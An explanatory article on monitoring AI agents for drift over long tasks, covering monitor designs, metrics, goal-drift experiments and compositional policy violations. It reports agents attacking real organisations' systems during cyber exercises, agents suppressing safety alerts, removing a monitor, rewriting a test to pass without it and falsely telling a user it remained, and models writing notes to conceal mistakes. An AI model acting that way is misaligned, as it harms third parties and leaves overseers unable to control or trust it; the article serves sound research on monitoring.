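# Monitoring AI agents for gradual drift across a whole task

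## Steps, trajectories, violations and drift

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a company's email account. Monitoring an agent means reviewing those actions and raising an alarm when something goes wrong. The monitor may be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model, and it often judges one action at a time. A series of actions that each look acceptable can still take an agent far from what its user asked for. Researchers use the word "drift" for several kinds of movement away from the user's request, and how easily a monitor misses drift depends partly on which kind it is.

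### The agent loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the basic agent loop in its developer documentation. The model receives a request, along with its instructions and a list of tools. It replies with text, tool calls, or both. The surrounding program runs the tools and returns the results to the model, which chooses what to do next. The cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. In the documentation's example, a user asks the agent to fix code that is failing its tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again, and reports that all three now pass. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls.

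A step is one action together with what the agent observes in return, such as a command that runs the tests and the three failures it reports. A trajectory, or run, is the full ordered record of an agent's steps on one task, and a prefix is the part of that record so far. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes a step as $c_t = (a_t, o_t)$, an action and an observation, and the prefix after $t$ steps as $(q, c_1, \ldots, c_t)$, where $q$ is the task. The notation includes the task because nobody can tell from the actions alone whether an agent has left its task.

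Researchers tend to test monitors on short runs. The 596 runs in *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) average 24.0 steps, and the 357 in *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) average 8.3. These runs are weak evidence about jobs that last for hours.

A trajectory is also different from an outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends its run by announcing a booking. The announcement is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A good outcome can follow from bad steps. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs of shop-assistant agents against five rules, one of which limited refunds to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card. Of the 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one rule. Breaking a stated rule is a violation, whatever the outcome. A run can also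 fail without a violation, and 75 of the 94 failed runs broke none of the five rules.

### What a monitor receives and returns

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor that reviews actions before they run and blocks or allows them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the input so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions.

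Other monitors return a number. The one in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) is an LLM judge, a language model that rates an agent's behaviour. It reads the situation, the task and the sequence of steps, then gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100. After every step, the PrefixGuard monitor updates a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. It raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold.

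The steps a monitor sees can differ from the steps it judges. A per-step check judges each step alone or with only the last few steps as context. A trajectory-level monitor bases its verdict on the whole prefix or the whole run. Claude Code's monitor falls somewhere between these, since it sees much of the session but judges one proposed action.

Monitors also differ in whether they review a run afterwards or while it is happening. Huang and colleagues compare the first kind to an aircraft's black box and the second to an alarm in the cockpit. *StepSafe* (2026) makes the same distinction, pointing out that flagging an action after the harm can help with diagnosis but can't prevent the harm. Some live monitors act even before a step is complete. The one in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) waits until the agent has chosen its next action, adds that action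 provisionally to the record, checks the updated record for drift, and only then lets the action run. A monitor that steps in this early has to judge the action without knowing what it will return.

Reviewing a completed run is still difficult, even though the reviewer has more information than a live monitor. The auditor in HINTBench receives a completed run, judges whether it was safe overall, and lists the risky steps and the type of failure at each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 out of 100 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. Its score fell to 45.88 when it also had to locate the risky steps to within three steps and name the broad category of each. The only direct comparison suggests that live review is harder still. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors looked for errors in models' written reasoning. Their balanced accuracy was 0.614 when they judged step by step and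 0.637 when they had the completed reasoning without its answer, where guessing gives 0.5. The two set-ups differed in more than timing, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of monitoring live.

### Three patterns that share a name

Drift is a sustained movement of an agent's behaviour away from the reference a monitor compares it against, which may be a written rule, the task the user authorised, or the agent's own earlier behaviour. Drift may or may not end in a violation. Published work uses the word more loosely, covering patterns that differ in what a monitor must remember to detect them.

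Sometimes acceptable steps combine into a violation. For example, an agent's job may require it to read a confidential file and later to email someone outside the company. If the email contains the file's contents, the two steps together are a data leak. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this "safety drift" and define it as a run in which every action passes when judged in its immediate context, but the run as a whole breaks a safety property. This can happen in as few as two steps, without any gradual change.

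To detect such a combination, a monitor needs a record of what the agent has already accessed. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor keeps only three facts: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can rise during a run but never fall, so a confidential file opened at step 2 still counts when the agent sends an email at step 20. This method needs few resources, but it is crude. It records that an email followed access to sensitive data but doesn't check what the email contains, so it can't distinguish an agent that removed every private detail from one that leaked them.

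Behaviour can also get slightly worse at each step. Suppose a shop gives an agent a queue of refund requests. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase and lets the agent make reasonable exceptions. The agent makes its first exception for a customer who was in hospital and wrote on day 32. It makes the next for a customer who wrote on day 34 with a reason that is almost as good, and later exceptions follow the same pattern.

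| Exception | Days since purchase | Days past the 30-day limit | Days past the previous exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 34 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 37 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 44 | 14 | 4 |
| 6 | 48 | 18 | 4 |
| 7 | 53 | 23 | 5 |
| 8 | 58 | 28 | 5 |

A monitor that compares each exception with the previous one never finds a difference of more than five days, even though the distance from the written limit grows from 2 days to 28. To detect this drift, the monitor needs to store a fixed starting point and track the distance from it. If it kept recomputing the starting point from recent decisions, the starting point would drift along with the agent.

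None of the eight refunds is a violation, because the policy uses the word "reasonable" instead of a number. If the shop had set a maximum of, say, 14 days past the limit, a simple check on each refund would have stopped the sixth. Such rules are common. For example, Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires the refund to be no more than 100. This rule would catch a single refund of 101 but miss a long series that gradually rises from 20 to 99.

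*Agent Drift* (2026) uses "drift" in this sense of progressive decline. One of its examples is a financial analysis agent whose reports gradually shift from the language of risk to that of opportunity, though nobody told it to change its tone. The paper's 342 cases are theoretical projections, so they show how people use the term but provide little evidence of how often agents behave this way.

Suppose that after the eighth exception, the refund agent changes 30 days to 60 in the policy document so that it can settle such requests faster. Until then it was applying the shop's policy, though perhaps too generously. By changing the policy itself, the agent has taken on a different task from the one the shop assigned, and this would be true even if it had changed 30 days to 31.

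*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He et al., 2026) describes a close parallel. A support agent is asked to find out why one user can't log in. It concludes that the organisation's password policy is to blame and starts changing password rules for other users. The paper distinguishes checking whether an action serves the agent's current objective from checking whether anyone authorised that objective. Rewriting the refund policy does help to clear refund requests, so a monitor that makes only the first check will approve it.

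Agents need some freedom to go beyond the literal request. Siu and colleagues count looking up account flags as a legitimate part of investigating the login problem, even though the user never mentioned the flags. A monitor therefore has to keep a record of the task as the user gave it and any changes the user approved later. It also helps to record what the agent has already finished. He, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* that an agent may leave its task just by carrying on after it has done what the user asked, and that the final product may still be correct.

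Once the refund agent has edited the policy document to say 60 days, all eight earlier exceptions comply with it. A monitor that looks up the current policy each time would find nothing wrong with them. The monitor therefore needs its own copy of the original policy, stored where the agent can't change it.

A change of task may not show in every later step either. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines "behavioral drift" by an onset step, from which the run no longer matches any faithful way of doing the task. Later steps can still look perfectly on-task. The refund agent might rewrite the policy and then process an ordinary return from ten days ago. If the monitor treats that return as a sign of recovery and clears its record, it loses the evidence of the drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)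 uses another term, "goal drift", for when a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall goal. Settling requests quickly is one such subgoal.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUC

The detection rate is the share of bad runs on which a monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good runs on which it raises one. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their monitor on 72 runs, 38 with a violation and 34 without. It raised an alarm on 36 of the 38, a detection rate of 94.7%, and on 4 of the 34, a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. Both rates are quite uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95% intervals are 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false alarms.

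A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every run detects everything. *StepSafe* uses a score called J, which equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for any monitor that ignores its input, whether it flags every run, no runs or a random share.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common bad runs are, as well as on the monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 runs were bad, a monitor with Dhodapkar and Pishori's rates would raise nine or ten correct alarms and about 117 false ones.

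It also matters whether a monitor's error rates are measured per call or per run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their approval prompts. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automated monitor blocked 937 (89%). In an earlier evaluation, the same monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. If these errors were independent, a harmless run of 100 calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one false block. Anthropic can tolerate this because a blocked agent only has to retry. A monitor that ended the run at its first alarm would need a lower false-alarm rate per call.

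The AUC measures how well a monitor's scores separate bad cases from good ones, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three bad runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four good runs score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad run scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs of a bad run and a good run, so the AUC is 0.75. A threshold of 0.55 would catch two of the three bad runs and raise one false alarm. Lowering it to 0.35 would catch all three and raise a second false alarm, but the AUC would stay the same.

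He and colleagues measured AUC on runs in which every step used legitimate tools but the run as a whole left the authorised task. One common signal, based on how uncertain a language model is about the text, scored between 47% and 56%, which is close to guessing. The best of the nine single-step signals they tried reached 73.49%. When a language model instead scored how far the runs had departed from the assigned role, goal and evidence, the AUC was between 97% and 99%, but this used completed runs, which would not be available to a live monitor.

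## How agents change over a long task

One way to measure drift is to give an agent a job in which every decision counts either for or against its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) did this in *Technical Report* with a simulated investment fund. The agent, a language model acting as portfolio manager, was instructed at the start either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. In each simulated quarter, it saw new share prices and used its tools to buy and sell. The shares came in two groups, one for each goal, so no purchase could serve both.

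The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have long since replaced these four, so their scores are out of date, but the scoring method and the search for a cause are still useful.

### Scoring drift against an undisturbed run

Even an agent that sticks to its goal may trade imperfectly. To allow for this, Arike and colleagues first ran each agent with nothing but its goal: it held no shares and nobody put pressure on it. That run served as the baseline. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that the agent put into the right group in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the same share in the test run, then

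$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that put 80% of its money into the right shares in the baseline run and 60% in the test run would score 0.2. Idle money also lowers $\phi_e$, so the score counts failing to invest as drift. The researchers averaged the score over 20 pairs of runs.

In the first test, the agent traded for 30 quarters under pressure to favor the competing goal. It read news articles about rival funds doing better, emails from unhappy stakeholders and unrelated technical questions. Once it began to drift, it also read articles praising the new strategy. No message told it to change its goal. When the prompt simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those with the emissions goal. Adding a few sentences that called this the agent's "one and only goal"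 reduced drift significantly in every case. Without those sentences, even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model in the later tests, scored above 0.9 on the profit goal, so the test largely measured how firmly the prompt stated the goal.

The second test was harder. The agent had to pursue profit as a means to an end, notice when the fund reached a set target, and then return to cutting emissions for ten quarters. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. All the models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero in 240 runs.

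Sonnet did drift slightly on a second measure, which covered what the agent failed to sell. This score compares the proportion of the final portfolio still in the wrong group with the proportion in the baseline run. It was consistently higher than the score for actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, spent its new money almost perfectly, so a monitor that checked each purchase would have found little wrong. But after a long profit phase, it kept more and more of the shares it should have sold.

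### Imitating the run so far

A longer profit phase might cause drift because the original instruction is further away, or because the agent copies what it has been doing. Arike and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. First they replaced the profit phase with one message that repeated a single token until it was as long as the original text. Except in Haiku's failure to sell, drift fell well below its earlier level, so distance from the instruction explained little of it.

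Next, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies in the record, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. However, an agent that copied the random strings couldn't use its trading tools, and the scoring treated that as complete drift. The test is therefore better evidence that models imitate their earlier replies than that they take on a new goal. Most of the correlations between the two tests were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

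Imitating its own earlier actions can also keep an agent from drifting. In the pressure test, an agent that began well could continue to do well by repeating its first decisions. In the test with a temporary goal, it could not rely on repetition, because it had to go against most of its earlier actions. This may be why a firm prompt nearly eliminated drift in the pressure test but not in the temporary-goal test.

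In a last experiment, the researchers swapped histories between the steadiest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the least steady, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase that Sonnet had written. Sonnet bought wrong shares for the first time when it continued one that GPT-4o mini had written. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant either, but the design was promising.

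### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) built a larger study around that swap. They used the same trading simulation with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two ran both with and without extended reasoning. The study dropped the baseline run and scored each quarter by what the fund held at the time. A fund entirely in the right shares scores 0, an even split scores 0.5, and one entirely in the wrong shares scores 1. Unlike a running total, this score can return to zero when an agent corrects itself.

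With a profit goal and 30 quarters of pressure, the newer models showed no drift apart from small fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted as before. The researchers then gave each newer model a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked it to continue for ten more quarters, repeating this ten times per model. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to bring the fund back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

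The same thing happened after a change of goal. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 32 quarters with a temporary emissions goal and for ten quarters afterward, and then a newer model took over. GPT-5.1 was the only newer model that consistently reached a score of zero within ten quarters. Most of the others treated profit as the goal when spending each new budget, but they left the old emissions shares in the fund, much as Haiku had.

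An agent's past actions can also keep it pursuing an outdated goal. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then researchers rewrote the original instruction to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude with extended reasoning mostly did too.

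These results make sense because a language model chooses its next action based on the text in front of it, which contains both the instruction and the run so far. The instruction may be only a few sentences, while the run contains dozens of examples of what this agent does in this job. If those examples go against the instruction, the model has two conflicting guides to what is normal. An agent's early mistakes can therefore make later ones more likely, and a fresh agent that receives the record can pick up the same problem.

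This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.1 read the same records and recovered. A general tendency to prioritize the original instruction over later messages doesn't explain the difference either. When Menon and colleagues had a user message openly contradict the instruction, Qwen3-235B followed the instruction more faithfully than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most likely to follow a drifted record. Some of the apparent drift was confusion, since GPT-5-mini held perfectly to its goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares it already owned.

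The pressure experiment also started from a single drifted run, so it can't show how much the result depends on the details of that run. The effect was weaker in a second setting, where agents were assigned to order an emergency-room queue with insured patients first but were under pressure to put the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund, but also that models may have their own views about who should be treated first. Drift in this experiment meant moving towards medical need, which shows that a drift score measures distance from an assigned goal, not whether the goal was good.

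### Longer runs and self-written summaries

When the record of a long task outgrows what a model can read at once, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that these summaries can pass on bad instructions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), an unreleased research model wrote unrelated instructions into its own summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During the training of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies wrote notes instructing themselves to conceal mistakes from the user. These notes contained explicit instructions for a successor, whereas a drifted record influences it by example. The number of notes doesn't show how often the model obeyed them.

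OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes limited internal use of a model that could work unattended for very long periods. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer. It gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The finding suggests that distance from the instruction may matter more in jobs lasting days than it did in the trading simulation.

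An experiment by Anthropic helps distinguish forgetting from imitation. Anthropic replayed a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, starting from points close to the harmful actions. In some replays, it inserted a message reminding the model which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, 45% when two did and 40% when three did. It never stopped without a reminder. A model that can follow thousands of words of text is unlikely to have forgotten a message from three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's recent activity overrides the instruction, and it saw the same pattern in two other incidents.

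### Sudden turns in Anthropic's incidents

That run was one of seven in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Each incident took place during a cybersecurity exercise in which a Claude model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and the models entered real organisations' systems. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, far longer than the runs researchers usually use to test monitors.

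Anthropic numbered the actions and published timelines for three of the runs.

| Model | Actions in the run | Turn towards a real target | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | Actions 60–69: decides to publish a malicious software package | Reaches the internet at action 30 |
| Internal research model | 1,329 | Actions 740–767: takes outside machines for practice targets | Finds its assigned target offline at action 486 |
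| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | Actions 1,816–1,838: finds a real company and attacks it | About 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the practice target |

None of these looks like the refund agent, whose exceptions grew by a few days at a time. Opus 4.7 spent most of its run on the task it had been given. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and was attacking it within about 20 actions. A monitor looking for a gradual change in its choice of target would have found nothing in the first 1,800 actions. The research model changed course after its target shut down, although it did spend some time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica.

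Mythos 5 settled on its plan in the first 4% of the run and then spent more than 1,300 actions getting into a position to carry it out, but its methods escalated along the way. It looked for money to pay for something it needed, and after publishing the package it used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

The model's statements about the consequences changed more gradually. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The figure was around 60% until about action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when the model published the package. It jumped back to about 40% after the second time a summary replaced the full record, so a summary can evidently break a pattern as well as pass one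 on.

The model could recognise evidence that it was working on real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The comparison favours the separate copies, because Anthropic asked them directly whether the systems were real. Even so, the model seems to have learned from the accumulated record to treat everything as part of the exercise.

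An LLM judge can pick up the same belief from the agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors for completed runs flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, which kept describing the internet as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. More context doesn't always help a monitor if the agent under review wrote it.

Anthropic also had other models continue the incident records for a single turn, a test roughly comparable to the takeover experiments in the trading simulation. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to go ahead in about 23% of replays, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. But on the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% of the time. Resistance to one bad record is evidently a poor guide to resistance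 to another. Mythos 5 could also be expected to do worst on its own record, because Anthropic chose that record for the model's failure there.

Anthropic investigated four runs by Opus 4.7 but published a timeline only for the one with the most aggressive actions. For the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the order of the main events but not the number of actions between them. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task but couldn't because of another configuration error, and later entered an outside system.

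Anthropic's search methods also favoured sudden departures. It found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and the fourth in a further set of records that this scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Searches like these find agents that crossed a clear boundary, but would miss one that slowly lowered its standards inside a permitted system. The incidents therefore don't show how often such drift happens, or how many failures develop slowly enough to be caught early.

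### Instructions that loosened in stages

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases at OpenAI in October 2026 that come closer to gradual change, although what changed was the agents' reading of an instruction. In the first, a researcher asked an agent to collect employee feedback from Slack and told it not to post anything there. When the job's safety monitor stalled, the agent at first decided that the rule didn't apply to automatic safety alerts. A subordinate agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts suppressed, so the monitor kept recording problems but nobody was notified.

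In the second case, a user asked an agent to copy part of an existing program. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subordinate agent, it softened that instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Both agents took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that passed only if there was none. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, the agent wrongly said it wasn't.

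The requirement went from "never" to "as appropriate" to the opposite of the original, and each version became the standard for what followed. The refund agent did much the same when it changed 30 days to 60 in the shop's policy. The second case needed only one hand-off between agents, though, so it was gradual in the sense that it had stages, which may have been very close together. Press accounts give the sequence but not the number of actions, the time between stages, or what led the first agent to reverse its decision.

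OpenAI said the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The company doesn't know whether the agents misunderstood why monitoring matters or tend to avoid it. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI plans to investigate by rerunning agents from the same point in the record, among other tests.

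## What a check on single steps cannot see

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Policy Violations* that a check can be right about every step and still miss a violation. In their example, a company lets an agent buy office supplies. No single purchase may exceed $100 without approval, and the day's total may not exceed $250. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the $100 limit, but the third brings the total to $270, which breaks the daily limit.

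### The same step gets the same verdict

A per-step check that sees only the current step is a function $f$ from a step to a verdict. If step $t$ of run A is the same as step $s$ of run B, then

$$c^A_t = c^B_s \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(c^A_t) = f(c^B_s),$$

whatever came before in either run. The third purchase of $90 is the same step as the first, so the check has to flag both or neither. If it flags neither, it misses the violation. If it flags both, it raises a false alarm on every day when the agent buys only one item at that price. A more capable model would do no better, because the information it needs isn't in its input. Adding randomness doesn't help either, since the check would then flag both purchases equally often.

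If every step of a bad run also appears in some good run, a single-step check that never raises a false alarm on good runs will miss the bad run, because it can't flag any of those steps.

The argument holds strictly only when the steps are identical. A drifting agent's steps often differ slightly from a faithful agent's, which is why the best of nine single-step signals could reach an AUC of about 73% on drifting runs. The argument also depends on what information a check receives, which may include more than the step it evaluates. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that evaluates one proposed action at a time but receives the user's request and all the earlier steps, so it can treat the third purchase differently from the first.

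In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured the effect of leaving relevant evidence out of a judge's input. A script handled refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk. Mohammadi then inserted one fault into copies of these runs. In some copies, for example, the agent issued the right refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. The agent's final reply to the customer stayed the same.

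An LLM judge with 14 billion parameters read only the customer's request and the final reply. On four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, and gave both runs the same verdict in all 151 pairs that Mohammadi compared.

The same model then received the full runs and an instruction to check each step. It flagged all 200 faults of these kinds and none of 100 correct runs, though with so few correct runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The instruction mattered too. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of all the faulty runs and every correct one, so the full record did not help it tell them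 apart.

### Windows and longer memories

Some checks also receive the last few steps. With a window of $k$ steps, the verdict depends on $(c_{t-k+1}, \ldots, c_t)$, so two runs that end in the same $k$ steps get the same verdict. A window of three would reveal three purchases in a row. But if the agent looks up the same two prices before each purchase, every window that ends in a purchase contains two look-ups and one purchase, so the third purchase again looks like the first. A longer window only increases the number of steps needed to hide the pattern, and ordinary work such as reading files can push an earlier step out of view even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

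A monitor can do better without storing the whole run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor for a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor remembers only whether the program has read a file yet. Once the program has read one, the monitor blocks every message after that, no matter how many steps later.

This rule also blocks harmless messages, such as those unrelated to the file. Schneider points out that monitors of this kind prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than "no leaks".

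*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) proved that a monitor that preserves more distinctions between past runs can enforce more rules. Monitors with no memory can enforce the fewest. Fong also studied monitors that record which events have occurred but not their order or number. This is enough to stop a consultant from working with two competing companies. But the purchasing agent's daily limit requires a running total, because three identical purchases leave the same set of events as one.

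Even when a reviewer has the relevant steps, it may fail to combine them. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) gave a 12-billion-parameter model a list of each run's tool calls, including details such as amounts and account numbers. The model's AUC was 0.963 for rules about a single action, such as cancelling a reservation. It was 0.496, no better than chance, for two rules that required combining actions, one of which was a $100 limit on the total charged or refunded. The list had a length limit and left out the user's messages, so missing information may explain some of the failure. An ordinary program is still a safer choice for adding up purchases.

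### Violations without a faulty step

Kurady and colleagues define a compositional policy violation as a workflow in which every step satisfies the rule applied to it, but the workflow as a whole breaks the rule that governs it. They describe four types, mostly with examples from commercial insurance. The examples show how such violations can happen, but they ran no experiment, so they report no detection rates or estimates of how common the violations are.

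| Type | Example | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum violation | Three $90 purchases break a $250 daily limit | A running total |
| Threshold laundering | An account with $210,000 in past losses passes a $250,000 limit; a later document adds $75,000, and nothing repeats the check | The final total of $285,000 and the original rule |
| Authority creep | An application has four exceptions, and three or more require a senior decision; processing steps remove three of them before the count | The original evidence for each exception |
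| Context collapse | A series of summaries keeps only one of five facts that mattered to the decision | The original documents |

Running the check last would fix the insurance example of threshold laundering. Kurady and colleagues accept that this works for a single quantity, but note that a workflow may have several quantities that become final at different times.

Context collapse is the closest to gradual drift. In the example, three successive summaries differ from their inputs by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07 on an illustrative scale, and each passes a faithfulness check. The last differs from the original submission by 0.19, enough to change the decision from referring the application to accepting it. One summary keeps a past loss of $180,000 but drops the words "under investigation". A reviewer who compares each summary only with the previous one would have the same trouble as the monitor that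 compared each late refund with the previous exception.

Authority creep shows why it can be hard to blame any one step. If an application has four exceptions and one is removed, three remain and it still goes to a senior person. Removing another brings the count below the threshold. If the two steps ran in the opposite order, the other removal would bring the count below the threshold.

However, the example is ambiguous. One step removes an exception because two locations turn out to be the same address, and another removes a loss that the record already contains. Kurady and colleagues say that correcting a plain error doesn't count as authority creep. If both were plain errors, the application only ever had two real exceptions, and nobody had to escalate it. A monitor therefore needs to judge whether each removal was correct, as well as track the removals. Kurady and colleagues also note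 that if the monitor and the agent are similar language models, they may make the same mistaken judgement.

Kurady and colleagues conclude that a monitor shouldn't judge compliance from a window of steps when the policy covers the whole run. For the purchasing agent, the monitor only needs to keep a running total, but to detect authority creep or context collapse, it must be able to return to the original evidence.

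### A monitor that keeps three facts

Dhodapkar and Pishori compared a monitor that has a memory with LLM judges that see one step or three. The three facts their monitor keeps make up the state $(d, p, r)$:

- $d$ is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed: none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials.
- $p$ is the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
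- $r$ is how far its latest action can be reversed: fully, partially or not at all.

If the next action has the values $(d', p', r')$, the new state is

$$(\max(d, d'),\ \max(p, p'),\ r').$$

The first two values can therefore never decrease. There are $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ possible states. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each state a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A state is violated if the agent has accessed sensitive data or credentials, has used the network and has just done something irreversible. After a violation, the run keeps the violated label until it ends.

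A short run shows how the rules work.

| Action | Most sensitive data | Most powerful tool | Latest action | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Reading | Reversible | Safe |
| Read an internal memo | Internal | Reading | Reversible | Safe |
| Save a draft report | Internal | Writing files | Reversible | Mild |
| Open customer records | Sensitive | Writing files | Reversible | Mild |
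| Email the report to a client | Sensitive | Network | Irreversible | Violated |

If the agent had skipped the customer records and sent the same email, the final level would have been mild. A check on the email alone could not distinguish the two runs.

The rules can also report a violation when no data has leaked. Suppose the agent emails the report and then opens the customer records, so the level becomes critical. If the agent then permanently deletes a temporary file, and the monitor treats the deletion as irreversible, the level becomes violated. The agent has sent nothing since opening the records, but the state still contains "sensitive" and "network" from separate steps.

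### From risk levels to predictions

To predict violations, Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved from one level to another. They used 2,375 moves from 285 runs. Each row below shows where an agent at a given level was after its next step.

| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
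| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

This table is a transition matrix, $P$. In the model, the next level depends only on the current one, so the sequence of levels is a Markov chain. The chance that an agent at level $i$ reaches a violation within $h$ steps is the entry of $P^h$ in row $i$ and the "violated" column.

For an agent at the mild level, the chance within two steps is

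$$0.13 + (0.74 \times 0.13) + (0.13 \times 0.07) \approx 0.24.$$

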